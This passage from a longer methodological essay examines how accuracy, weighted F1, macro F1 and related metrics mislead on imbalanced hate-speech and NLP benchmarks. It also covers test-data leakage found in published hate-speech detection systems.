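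To measure the effect of boosting, the team compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones. They reported that abusive and hateful tweets from the random sample made up about 4%. This appears to be a share of all 20,000 tweets, because normal tweets from the random sample make up only about 35% on the same scale. If so, about 8% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful, which also fits the 18.5% for the whole corpus. A rate of 8% would be well above the team's own ceiling of 3% for Twitter, perhaps because their definition of "abusive" includes profanity that only shows strong emotion.

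The boosting also tied the labels to particular words. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) searched the published corpora for slurs and swear words from the same two sources and found at least one in 99% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 32% of Founta's. By their counts, a rule that flags every tweet in Founta's corpus containing a listed word would, without any training, have a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.82 on abusive and hateful tweets together.

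Wulczyn and colleagues documented the effect of their search most clearly, because they labelled a random sample first. They extracted 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another, and had at least ten workers judge each comment in a small subset. Of 37,611 random comments, 0.9% were personal attacks. To get enough attacks to train on, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the rate in the combined corpus to 11.7%, about 13 times the rate in the random sample. A classifier that never predicts an attack would be 99.1% accurate on the random comments and 88.3% on the combined corpus.

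Jigsaw, a Google unit, used Wikipedia talk-page comments again in a toxicity contest that it opened in December 2017 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. A comment could carry any of six labels or none. Van Aken and colleagues counted 223,549 comments, of which 201,081 had no label, 21,384 were "toxic" and 689 were "threat", or 292 comments without a label for every threat. A classifier that assigned no labels to any comment would get 96.3% of the yes-or-no label decisions right, much like the trivial rejector on the Reuters news stories.

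| Corpus | Class shares | Largest class ÷ smallest | Majority-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 16,914 tweets | Neither 68.3%, sexist 20.0%, racist 11.7% | 5.9 | 68.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues, 24,783 tweets | Offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8%, hate 5.8% | 13.4 | 77.4% |
| Founta and colleagues, published file of 99,996 tweets | Normal 53.9%, abusive 27.2%, spam 14.0%, hateful 5.0% | 10.8 | 53.9% |
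| Wulczyn and colleagues, 115,737 comments | No attack 88.3%, attack 11.7% | 7.5 | 88.3% |
| Kaggle toxicity contest, 223,549 comments | No label 89.9%, at least one label 10.1% | 8.9 | 89.9% |

The shares in the row for Founta and colleagues differ from those in their paper because they added tweets after writing it. They had said they planned to add more boosted data, which would explain why the combined share of abusive and hateful tweets rose from 18.5% to 32%. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* removes the 14,030 spam tweets, which leaves 62.6% normal, 31.6% abusive and 5.8% hateful.

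Other researchers received only a list of tweet identifiers and had to download the texts again, after people had deleted some tweets and Twitter had removed others. *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) cites a count by Osho and colleagues, who recovered about 69,000 of the original 80,000 tweets. In that copy 62% were normal, 20% abusive, 14% spam and 4% hateful, and without the spam the normal share would be 72%. Madukwe and colleagues could find only 18,943 of the tweets in June 2020. The majority-class baseline for "the Founta dataset" therefore ranges from 54% to 72%, and a classifier with 70% accuracy would be well above the baseline on one copy and below it on another.

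### An F1 of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.51

Waseem and Hovy tested a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature of a text, using runs of up to four characters as features. They reported a precision of 72.9%, a recall of 77.8% and an F1 of 73.9, but gave no separate scores for racism and sexism and did not say how they averaged. If they weighted the classes by size, the recall equals the accuracy and beats the majority-class baseline by about nine points. If they weighted the classes equally, the baseline recall is 33.3%, and the model beats it by about 44 points.

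Davidson and colleagues also settled on logistic regression, with features such as words, parts of speech and sentiment. They reported an overall precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.90. For hate speech alone, they reported a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, which give an F1 of 0.51.

The paper does not specify the kind of average, but it must have been weighted by class size. An unweighted mean of the three classes' precision could not have exceeded (0.44 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.81, even with perfect precision on the other two, and micro-averaging would have made precision and recall identical. In the weighted average, offensive tweets have a weight of 0.774 and hateful ones a weight of 0.058. If the F1 on hate had been 0 and the other two scores had stayed the same, the overall F1 would still have been 0.87.

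A recall of 0.61 on 1,430 hateful tweets means that the model found about 870 and missed about 560. It also mislabelled about 960 of the 19,190 offensive tweets as hate speech, more than the number of hateful tweets it found. Davidson and colleagues stress that this is only 5% of the offensive tweets.

Even the hate scores may be too high. Davidson and colleagues write that they trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label every tweet in it. If the published figures come from that run, the model had already seen the right answers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simpler logistic regression on 80% of the same corpus and tested it on the rest. It had an F1 of 0.92 on offensive tweets, 0.87 on tweets that were neither, and 0.40 on hate. Weighted by class size, these give:

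0.774 × 0.92 + 0.168 × 0.87 + 0.058 × 0.40 = 0.71 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.88

The unweighted mean of the three class scores is 0.73. The corpus was built to study hate speech, but that class contributes 0.02 of the 0.88.

The 2017 model's weighted F1 of 0.90 is still a real improvement over the 0.68 scored by a classifier that labels every tweet "offensive". Most of the gain came from telling offensive tweets apart from harmless ones.

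### An F1 of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.17

In the *Crime Science* article *Hate is in the air! But where?*, Miró-Llinares, Moneva and Esteve (2018) tried to detect hate speech without looking at the words. They collected 200,880 tweets over three days after the London Bridge terrorist attack of June 2017, using one neutral hashtag, one expressing solidarity and one hostile to Islam. After removing duplicates, they had human judges read the remaining 35,433 tweets. With the duplicates restored, 9,488 tweets (4.7%) counted as hate speech.

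The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on metadata. One model used facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers. The other used facts about the tweet, such as its length and the number of retweets. For training they took 6,638 hateful tweets and the same number of neutral ones. Everything else went into the test set, which therefore held 184,754 neutral tweets and only 2,850 hateful ones, or 1.5%. The tweet-based model did better, with these results:

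| True label | Predicted neutral | Predicted hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (184,754 tweets) | 160,676 | 24,078 |
| Hate speech (2,850 tweets) | 397 | 2,453 |

The model found 86% of the hateful tweets, but 91% of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 was 0.93 on neutral tweets and 0.17 on hate speech. The article gives an average F1 of 0.92, which again follows from weighting by class size:

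0.985 × 0.929 + 0.015 × 0.167 = 0.915 + 0.003 = 0.918

A classifier that labels every tweet neutral would have had a weighted F1 of 0.98 and an accuracy of 98.5% on this test set. The model's accuracy was only 87.0%, but its macro F1 was slightly higher, at 0.55 against 0.50.

In their discussion, Miró-Llinares and colleagues set their 0.92 beside the 0.90 of Davidson and colleagues and two lower scores from other studies, and conclude that metadata do at least as well as methods that analyse the text. The figures do not support this:

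| Score | Davidson and colleagues | Miró-Llinares and colleagues, tweet-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision over classes, weighted | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average recall over classes, weighted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average F1 over classes, weighted | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Weighted F1 of the majority-class baseline | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Precision on hate | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Recall on hate | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| F1 on hate | 0.51 | 0.17 |

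The two averages differ by two points, but one is 22 points above its baseline and the other is 6 points below. The F1 scores on hate are also not strictly comparable, because hate makes up 5.8% of one test set and 1.5% of the other, and precision falls as a class gets rarer.

The tweet-based model could still be useful to someone with time to check its flags. Miró-Llinares and colleagues wanted to reduce the work of police and service providers, and they deliberately tried to miss few hateful tweets. About one in 66 tweets in the test set is hateful, compared with about one in 11 of the tweets the model flags. Someone who read only the flagged tweets would read 14% of the total and see 86% of the hateful tweets. The model's balanced accuracy is 0.87, but its MCC, which takes the false alarms into account, is 0.26.

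Another reason for caution is that the researchers put the duplicates back before they divided the data, so copies of one tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Retweet count and text length were the two most important variables in the model, and copies of a widely shared tweet would have much the same values for both. One rule the model learned was to classify a tweet as hate speech if it had 6,907 to 8,138 retweets, was longer than 107 characters, and appeared more than 262 minutes after the attack. This rule may fit a few popular tweets better than it fits hate speech in general.

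### Why authors reported averages

Davidson and colleagues reported the low scores for the hate class directly after the averages, added a confusion matrix, and spent most of their results section on the errors. Miró-Llinares and colleagues printed the scores for each class and the raw counts, so anyone can recalculate their results. Waseem and Hovy printed only averages, but they wanted to find out whether gender, location or text length helped a classifier, and one number per set of features is enough for that. Founta and colleagues presented a labelling method and reported no classifier scores.

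Software habits probably played a part too. Davidson and colleagues used the programming library scikit-learn. At the time, its standard report listed scores for each class and ended with a row headed "avg / total", which averaged those scores, weighted by class size. The last row of the table in *Hate is in the air!* has almost the same heading.

Averages also make it easy to compare a new result with an old one, but readers lose the detail. When Miró-Llinares and colleagues compared their model with that of Davidson and colleagues, they quoted both models' averages but neither model's score for the hate class.

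Wulczyn and colleagues evaluated their Wikipedia models by the area under the ROC curve, on which the best scored 0.966, and by the rank correlation between a model's scores and the share of workers who saw an attack. They did not use accuracy or weighted F1. The Kaggle contest first used cross-entropy loss. According to *Kaggle* (2018), a contestant's account, teams then spent their effort on adjusting the scale of their probabilities, and the organisers switched to the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the comments.

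The area under the ROC curve can look very good on rare classes. The best combination of models that van Aken and colleagues tried had an area of 0.983 on the Kaggle comments but a macro F1 of 0.79. Macro F1 also hid weak results on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected, where several models averaged about 0.78 over the three classes but scored about 0.50 on hate.

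## 2018 to 2019: benchmarks begin to score each class separately

Most early papers on hateful tweets gave one average for the whole dataset. In *Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang and Luo (2018) listed six studies that reported mainly micro averages and found only two that gave an F1 for each class. In one of those two, the best F1 on sexist tweets was 47 points below the micro F1 for the whole dataset, and in the other it was 11 points below. Zhang and Luo argued that a score that mostly reflects success on harmless posts is of little use to social media companies, which need software that finds hateful posts, or to the police, who need to know what kind of hate a message contains.

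### Seven Twitter datasets, class by class

Zhang and Luo ran their tests on seven Twitter datasets. Five go back to Waseem and Hovy: their original corpus, a smaller follow-up set with labels from amateurs, from experts or from a vote of both, and a combination of the corpus with the expert-labelled set. The sixth is the corpus of Davidson and colleagues, with the "offensive" and "neither" tweets merged into one non-hate class. The last holds tweets about refugees and Muslims. The table gives the scores of the better of their two new models:

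| Dataset | Tweets | Majority-class accuracy | Micro F1 | F1 on non-hate | Mean F1 on the hate classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's corpus | 16,093 | 68.4% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The same plus the follow-up set | 18,593 | 68.9% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Follow-up set, amateur labels | 6,579 | 81.8% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Follow-up set, expert labels | 6,559 | 86.9% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
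| Follow-up set, voted labels | 6,567 | 84.7% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 2,435 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Davidson and colleagues, two classes | 24,783 | 94.2% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The bottom row is the clearest case. A classifier that labels every tweet in that dataset non-hate has a micro F1 of 0.94 and a non-hate F1 of 2 × 0.942/1.942 = 0.97, exactly what the model scored. The model's F1 of 0.30 on hate is the only score that shows it learned anything.

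Micro F1 can hide progress as well as failure. On the follow-up set with voted labels, the new model raised the mean F1 on the hate classes from 0.58, the best earlier result, to 0.66. Macro F1 rose by 5 points and micro F1 by 1. These were the largest gains in the study, and they came mainly from racist tweets, where F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. That set has about 92 racist tweets, or 1.4% of the total. Zhang and Luo used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on one fifth of the data at a time, so each test set held about 18 racist tweets and a few lucky guesses could have changed the score substantially. On the much larger corpus of Davidson and colleagues, F1 on hate rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

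Zhang and Luo went back to micro F1 to compare their results with earlier papers, which reported little else. On the corpus of Davidson and colleagues, they compared their score of 0.94 with the original 0.90. The original score covered three classes and was 22 points above the majority-class baseline. Zhang and Luo counted offensive tweets as non-hate, which raises the baseline to 0.94, the same as their score.

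### The "long tail"

Why is hate harder to detect than its absence? Zhang and Luo thought that scarcity was only part of the answer, and that hateful tweets also lack words of their own. To test this they gave every tweet a uniqueness score:

uniqueness = different words in the tweet that occur only in its class / all different words in the tweet

A racist tweet with ten different words, one of which appears in no sexist or harmless tweet, scores 0.1. In the follow-up set with amateur labels, about half of the sexist tweets and half of the racist ones scored 0. Only 2% of the sexist tweets and 3% of the racist ones fell in the range that Zhang and Luo considered fairly easy to classify, compared with 17% of the non-hate tweets. They found similar patterns in all seven datasets and described hateful tweets as being in the "long tail" of each one, where few words indicate a tweet's class.

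The measure favours large classes, a flaw that Zhang and Luo do not discuss. If a word occurs in only two tweets and one of them is racist, the word counts as unique to racism only if the other is racist too. In the amateur-labelled set, this would happen by chance 1.9% of the time. If one of the tweets is non-hate, the chance that the other is also non-hate is 81.8%. Some of the gap in uniqueness therefore comes from class imbalance and would appear even if haters and everyone else used the same vocabulary. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the scores would show how much of the gap is due to imbalance.

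Waseem and Hovy's corpus holds about fifteen times as many racist tweets as the amateur-labelled set, but Zhang and Luo found that its long tail looked no better. They concluded that collecting more data or balancing the classes might not solve the problem, because people can use the same words whether or not they are expressing hate.

Zhang and Luo designed their models to get around this problem by looking at combinations of words. Both models start from a convolutional neural network, which learns to spot informative sequences of two, three or four words. The better model adds windows with gaps, so that it can connect "refugees" with "troublemakers" or "deported" when other words stand between them. The other adds a layer that tracks the order in which such sequences appear. Zhang and Luo then examined the tweets that their models classified correctly and an earlier network did not. On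 the amateur-labelled set, 38% of the extra tweets found by the model with the order-tracking layer had a uniqueness of 0. Nearly 30% of all tweets in that set score 0, so the gain in the tail was modest. On the two largest datasets derived from Waseem and Hovy, the share of extra tweets scoring 0 was often between 50% and 60%.

They also read a sample of 200 tweets to see what defeated every method, and sorted the errors into four groups:

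- 46% were implicit, such as a metaphor or a stereotype without any hostile word.
- 24% contained words that occur in both kinds of tweet. People call others "white trash" as an insult, for example, and also use it cheerfully of themselves.
- 18% made sense only with the rest of the conversation or a linked video.
- 12% had labels that Zhang and Luo themselves disputed, including a remark about a tennis match that annotators had marked as sexist.

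No choice of metric helps with these errors, and the last group means that a perfect F1 on hate would not even be desirable.

### GLUE: a different metric for each task

General language benchmarks were changing their scoring at the same time. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks in *GLUE*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, and chose metrics partly based on class balance. For CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, they used the MCC because the classes are uneven and uninformed guessing scores 0 on it. For two tasks about whether two sentences mean the same thing, they reported F1 as well as accuracy. Most of the other classification tasks have balanced classes, and for these they kept accuracy.

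The MCC worked as intended on CoLA. Two of the five pre-trained sentence encoders that Wang and colleagues tested scored exactly 0.0, and a third scored 4.5 out of 100. The accuracy of all three would have been roughly the share of examples with the more common label.

Accuracy worked less well on the Winograd task, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. About 65% of its test cases carry the same label, and no model beat the 65.1% that comes from always choosing it. Wang and colleagues disclosed that they entered 65.1 for every model, and this score counted towards each model's average even though none could do the task.

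F1 had a problem of its own on the news paraphrase task, where 68% of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. Here the positive class is the majority class. A model that always answers "yes" has perfect recall and a precision equal to the prevalence, so:

F1 of always answering "yes" = 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence)

When 68% of examples are positive, a classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 score of 0.81. If the test set has the same share of positives, five of the six models that Wang and colleagues trained on this task alone did worse, with F1 scores between 0.794 and 0.808. Their accuracies ran from 68.5% to 69.3%, barely above the baseline of 68%. Reporting F1 beside accuracy was supposed to guard against class imbalance, but on this task F1 made the models look better than accuracy did.

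| Prevalence of the positive class | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 7% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 68% | 0.81 |

A classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, so that score is no evidence of skill. *M-ArtAgent* (Liu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) reports this baseline for a test of whether one artist influenced another, which uses pictures and biographies and has 1,000 true pairs and 1,000 false ones. Two published methods scored below 0.667, and a third scored 0.674, with a precision of 56.8% and a recall of 83.0%. The always-"yes" rule has a macro F1 of 0.33 and an MCC of 0, so either measure would have shown that it can't tell true pairs from false ones.

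GLUE's leaderboard also averages accuracy and F1 on tasks that use both, then averages the scores across all nine tasks. A model that has learned nothing gets 0 on the grammar task, 65 on the Winograd task and about 74 on the news paraphrase task, so a point does not mean the same thing on every task.

Later papers did not always report both accuracy and F1. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) compares published scores on GLUE's other paraphrase task, which uses pairs of questions from the website Quora. One paper gives BERT, a language model often used as a baseline, a score of 71.2, and another gives it 89.2. The first appears to be an F1 and the second an accuracy. *SqueezeBERT* leaves two rival models out of its comparison for this reason. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses GLUE's mix of metrics, with the MCC for the grammar task, accuracy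 and F1 for news paraphrases, and accuracy for the rest.

### OffensEval ranks teams by macro F1

The Kaggle toxicity contest had by then settled on the area under the ROC curve, but the organisers of OffensEval, the largest competition on offensive tweets, chose to rank entries by macro F1, citing the "strong imbalance" of the classes. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest, which was part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Nearly 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results. The organisers set three sub-tasks and supplied 13,240 labelled tweets for training and 860 for testing.

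They also printed the score of every rule that always gives the same answer. For the commonest answer, the results are these:

| Sub-task | Test tweets | Accuracy of the commonest label | Macro F1 of the commonest label | Best team's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive or not | 860, of which 620 not offensive | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.829 |
| B: targeted insult or untargeted swearing | 240, of which 213 targeted | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.755 |
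| C: aimed at a person, a group or something else | 213, of which 100 at a person | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.660 |

Labelling every tweet "not offensive" gives that class an F1 of 2 × 620/(860 + 620) = 0.84 and the offensive class an F1 of 0, so the mean is 0.42.

Changing the metric changed how systems ranked. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) reports both accuracy and macro F1 for one team's entries. On sub-task B, the team's best system had a macro F1 of 0.60, 13 points above a baseline that gives every tweet the same label, but its accuracy of 0.88 was one point below the baseline's. A contest ranked by accuracy would have placed all three of the team's systems behind that baseline. On sub-task A, the three systems had the same accuracy, 0.80, but their macro F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.73.

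When a class is very small, a few predictions can change a macro average considerably. The 27 tweets with untargeted swearing accounted for half of the score on sub-task B. Suppose a system flags 26 tweets as untargeted and gets 15 of them right. Its macro F1 is 0.756, almost the winner's score. If it finds one more, its macro F1 rises by 1.4 points to 0.770. The gap between the first and second teams was 1.6 points. The winner of this sub-task used keyword rules and had come 76th on sub-task A, which may reflect the nature of the task but may also reflect how few tweets decided the result.

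### Two formulas under one name

A ranking by macro F1 also depends on which macro F1 the organisers mean. Opitz and Burst call the mean of the classes' F1 scores "averaged F1" and the other version "F1 of averages". For classifier B from the opening example, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.455 | 0.978 | 0.716 |
| Recall | 0.714 | 0.935 | 0.825 |
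| F1 | 0.556 | 0.956 | **0.756** (averaged F1) |

The F1 of averages, the harmonic mean of 0.716 and 0.825, is 0.767. It differs from averaged F1 because averaged F1 combines each class's precision only with that class's recall. In the F1 of averages, high precision on harmless posts can offset low precision on hateful ones before recall enters the calculation.

Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. The gap grows when a classifier over-predicts one class, which then has high recall and low precision while the neglected class has the reverse. In their extreme example, all the mistakes run in one direction, and the F1 of averages is 0.50 while averaged F1 is 0.02. If the same number of mistakes were split evenly between the two directions, both scores would be 0.02. The choice of formula can also change how classifiers rank. In another example, a bias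 towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

They also simulated random guessing on 1,000 datasets in which one class held 95% of the cases. The F1 of averages reached up to 0.56, while averaged F1 never passed about 0.41. For less extreme classifiers the two scores differed by at most about two points, but the teams in second to sixth place on OffensEval's sub-task A were less than one point apart.

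Published baselines do not show which of the two formulas an organiser used, because both give exactly the same score to a classifier that always predicts the same label. OffensEval's baseline score of 0.42 is therefore consistent with either formula.

Papers have continued to confuse the two versions of macro F1 since the warning. Grandini and colleagues, whose overview appeared a year later, define macro F1 as the F1 of averages, but their equation matches neither version. It divides the product of the two averages by the sum of their reciprocals, which would give classifier B 0.45. *L-VITeX* (2024), a computer vision paper on terrain exploration, describes the F1 of averages in words but prints the equation for averaged F1.

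### Opitz's objection to "because the data are imbalanced"

In 2024 Opitz collected the reasons that authors give for choosing a metric. Most say that the labels are imbalanced or that every class should have equal weight, and then name macro F1 or the MCC. The list includes OffensEval's justification. Opitz objects that these justifications don't explain what the authors want a score to do about the imbalance, or whether the chosen metric does it.

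Opitz defined five properties for checking metrics. A metric is monotonic if one more correct answer never lowers it and one more mistake never raises it. It is class-sensitive if the effect of an answer can depend on the class. The third property is that the metric is a plain mean of the scores for each class. The fourth is that its value stays the same when the class shares change but the rate of each kind of mistake within each class does not. The fifth is that classifiers that ignore the text have a known maximum score.

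| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Mean over classes | Unaffected by class shares | Known chance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Averaged F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 of averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Macro F1 therefore does not treat classes equally in the strict sense its users often have in mind. If classifier B's recall on each class stays the same, its macro F1 is 0.82 when half of the posts are hateful, 0.76 when 7% are, and 0.57 when 1% are, because its precision on hateful posts falls as they become rarer.

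Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, is the only metric in the table with all five properties, and Opitz suggests it for people who want a "macro" score. It can be understood as a bet. A player pays one coin for each prediction and, when it is right, collects fair odds, the total number of posts divided by the number in that class. In the opening example, a correct "hateful" pays 1,000/70 = 14.3 coins and a correct "harmless" pays 1,000/930 = 1.075. Classifier A, which always says "harmless", collects 930 × 1.075 = 1,000 coins on a stake of 1,000 and breaks even. Classifier B collects about 1,650, a profit of 650. The profit per post, 0.65, is Peirce's measure from 1884.

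A metric that is insensitive to class shares makes it easier to compare classifiers across corpora, but it also hides false alarms when the positive class is rare, as the dispute over the MCC showed. Macro F1 partly reflects these false alarms, but a reader who sees only a score of 0.57 cannot tell whether low precision or low recall is responsible.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers show that these habits have spread, though a few examples cannot show how common each one is. In *Are Prompts All You Need?*, Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025) had five language models sort software requirements into types. For lack of space, they printed only macro F1 and put precision, recall, weighted F1 and micro F1 in an online appendix. They chose macro F1 because accuracy, weighted F1 and micro F1 can all hide poor results on minority classes.

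Macro F1 is still hard to interpret on its own. One of Binkhonain and Alfayaz's tasks separates 187 security requirements from 323 others. Always answering "not security" earns a macro F1 of about 0.39, so DeepSeek-V3's 0.48 without any solved examples is a much weaker result than it looks. Another task has ten classes and 369 requirements, a tenth of which served as the test set. The smallest class has ten examples in all, so about one in the test set, but it counts for a tenth of the macro F1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.88 on that task, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.83 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.82, but Binkhonain and Alfayaz's statistical test put all three in the same group.

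Other authors still report accuracy first. In *Benchmarking Logistic Regression, SVM, Naive Bayes, and IndoBERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis*, Zahra, Afifah and colleagues (2026) classified 65,335 Indonesian product reviews as positive, neutral or negative. They name macro F1 as their main measure and warn that accuracy can mislead, but their abstract gives the best model's accuracy (97.60%) before its macro F1 (0.551).

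| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 97.6% | 0.974 | 0.551 |
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 0.963 | 0.329 |
| Logistic regression | 94.4% | 0.958 | 0.516 |
| IndoBERT | 88.7% | 0.927 | 0.509 |

If 97.5% of the reviews are positive, a classifier that calls every review positive has an accuracy of 97.5%, a weighted F1 of 0.963 and a macro F1 of 0.329. The naive Bayes model has the same three scores, so it almost certainly did little more than call every review positive. The best model's reported accuracy is then a tenth of a point above this baseline, or about 13 reviews in a test set of 13,067. Logistic regression and IndoBERT, an Indonesian version of BERT, are less accurate than the baseline but beat it by at least 18 points on macro F1.

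The comparison with IndoBERT is also uneven because, as Zahra and colleagues acknowledge, they trained it on about 1,800 reviews and the other models on about 52,000. At the same class shares, its training set held only about 45 reviews that were not positive. IndoBERT trails the best model by nine points in accuracy and four in macro F1.

Accuracy is not a misleading headline figure when the classes are nearly even. Sulaiman and Ahmad (2026), in *Hausa Hate Speech Detection Using Logistic Regression*, report 94% accuracy on tweets in Hausa, a West African language. They merged hateful and abusive tweets into one class, which left 642 positive and 687 negative examples in the test results. The majority-class baseline is 52%, and always answering "hate" would give an F1 of 0.65, compared with their model's 0.93. The merger removed the imbalance, but the 94% therefore does not measure how well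 the model separates hate speech from other abuse, which was the distinction that Davidson and colleagues' model handled worst.

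## 2019: replications find leaked test data and a few prolific authors behind the best scores

Macro F1 exposes a classifier that ignores the rare classes, but it is a fair score only if the classifier did not train on the test tweets. In 2017 and 2018, two teams published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on Waseem and Hovy's corpus of racist, sexist and harmless tweets, where other teams' neural networks reached about 0.80. Arango, Pérez and Poblete reran both systems in their 2019 paper *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. They got almost the same scores, but found that information from the test tweets had leaked into the training of both systems.

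### Two systems above 0.9

Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, built their system in two stages. They first trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, to sort the tweets into the three classes. The network represents each word by an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that it adjusts during training. They then kept only the embeddings, averaged them over the words of each tweet, and trained decision trees on the averages. The full system's weighted F1 was 0.930, against 0.753 for Waseem and Hovy's logistic regression.

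Two of their results look odd in hindsight. The LSTM alone scored 0.804, so passing its embeddings to decision trees added almost 13 points. The best version also started from random embeddings, while the version that started from GloVe, a set of embeddings other researchers had trained on two billion tweets, scored only 0.848. Badjatiya and colleagues called the advantage of random embeddings surprising.

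Agrawal and Awekar (2018), in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, set out to solve class imbalance. They used Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the Wikipedia comments of Wulczyn and colleagues, and about 12,000 posts from the question-and-answer site Formspring, of which 825 contain bullying. Their networks leaned towards the harmless label, so they oversampled, putting three copies of every bullying post into the data. One network's scores changed as follows:

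| Class | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring, bullying | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.40 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.90 |
| Twitter, racism | 0.67 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.96 |
| Twitter, sexism | 0.65 → 0.88 | 0.64 → 0.97 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.88 |

Oversampling tends to make a classifier flag more posts, which should raise recall and usually lowers precision somewhat. Here precision rose as well, by 32 points on Formspring.

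### Three copies of one tweet

Agrawal and Awekar wrote that they copied the posts "in the training data". But Arango and colleagues found that Agrawal and Awekar's published code copied the posts before splitting the data into training and test sets.

After the copying, the dataset might contain three copies of a sexist tweet about women who commentate on football, each labelled "sexist". The split then assigns each copy at random to the training set (with a probability of 85% in Arango and colleagues' worked example) or the test set (15%). If copies 1 and 3 go to the training set and copy 2 goes to the test set, the classifier trains on the tweet twice with the correct label, then has to label the same tweet in the test. It can do so by memorising the tweet, without learning anything about sexism.

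Harmless tweets have one copy each, so they never end up on both sides. That makes a simple rule possible: if a test tweet also occurs in the training set, call it hateful, and otherwise call it harmless. For 1,000 hateful tweets with three copies each, the rounded numbers are these:

| Where the three copies go | Hateful tweets | Their copies in the test set | Test copies with a twin in training |
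|---|---|---|---|
| All three in training | 614 | 0 | 0 |
| Two in training, one in test | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| One in training, two in test | 57 | 115 | 115 |
| All three in test | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 440 |

The rule finds 440 of the 450 hateful copies in the test set, a recall of 98%, and raises no false alarms. If the copying made the two classes equal in size, the rule's macro F1 is 0.99.

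Arango and colleagues calculated a much lower recall for this rule, 38%, and an average F1 of 66%. They based this on the 382 of 1,000 hateful tweets that have copies in both the training and test sets. But 614 of the 1,000 have no copy in the test set, so the rule cannot miss them there, and they do not belong in the calculation. The leak was therefore worse than the paper estimates, and memorising alone could have produced the published 0.94.

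Copying before the split also changes the prevalence in the test set. On Formspring it rises from about 7% to about 18%. A classifier that gained nothing from the leaked copies, and kept its recall of 0.40 and its false-alarm rate, would now score three true positives where it used to score one. Its precision would go from 0.52 to

3 × 0.52 / (3 × 0.52 + 0.48) = 0.76

and its F1 from about 0.45 to 0.53. Some of the jump in precision therefore comes from an easier test set.

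### Word embeddings learned from the test tweets

Badjatiya and colleagues made their mistake in the first stage, when they trained the LSTM on all the labelled tweets. They separated training from test tweets only for the decision trees. Suppose a misspelt name occurs in just one tweet, which is racist and in the test set. If the LSTM had trained only on the training tweets, the name's embedding would have stayed at its random starting point and been useless to the decision trees. Instead, the LSTM trained on this tweet and its label ten times, and each time it could shift the name's embedding towards those of other words in racist tweets. The embeddings of the test tweets therefore carried information about their labels.

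Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, noticed the same mistake and argued that it made the randomly initialised embeddings overfit, or match these particular tweets too closely. In their version of the system, GloVe embeddings did better than random ones, whereas Badjatiya and colleagues had been surprised to find the opposite.

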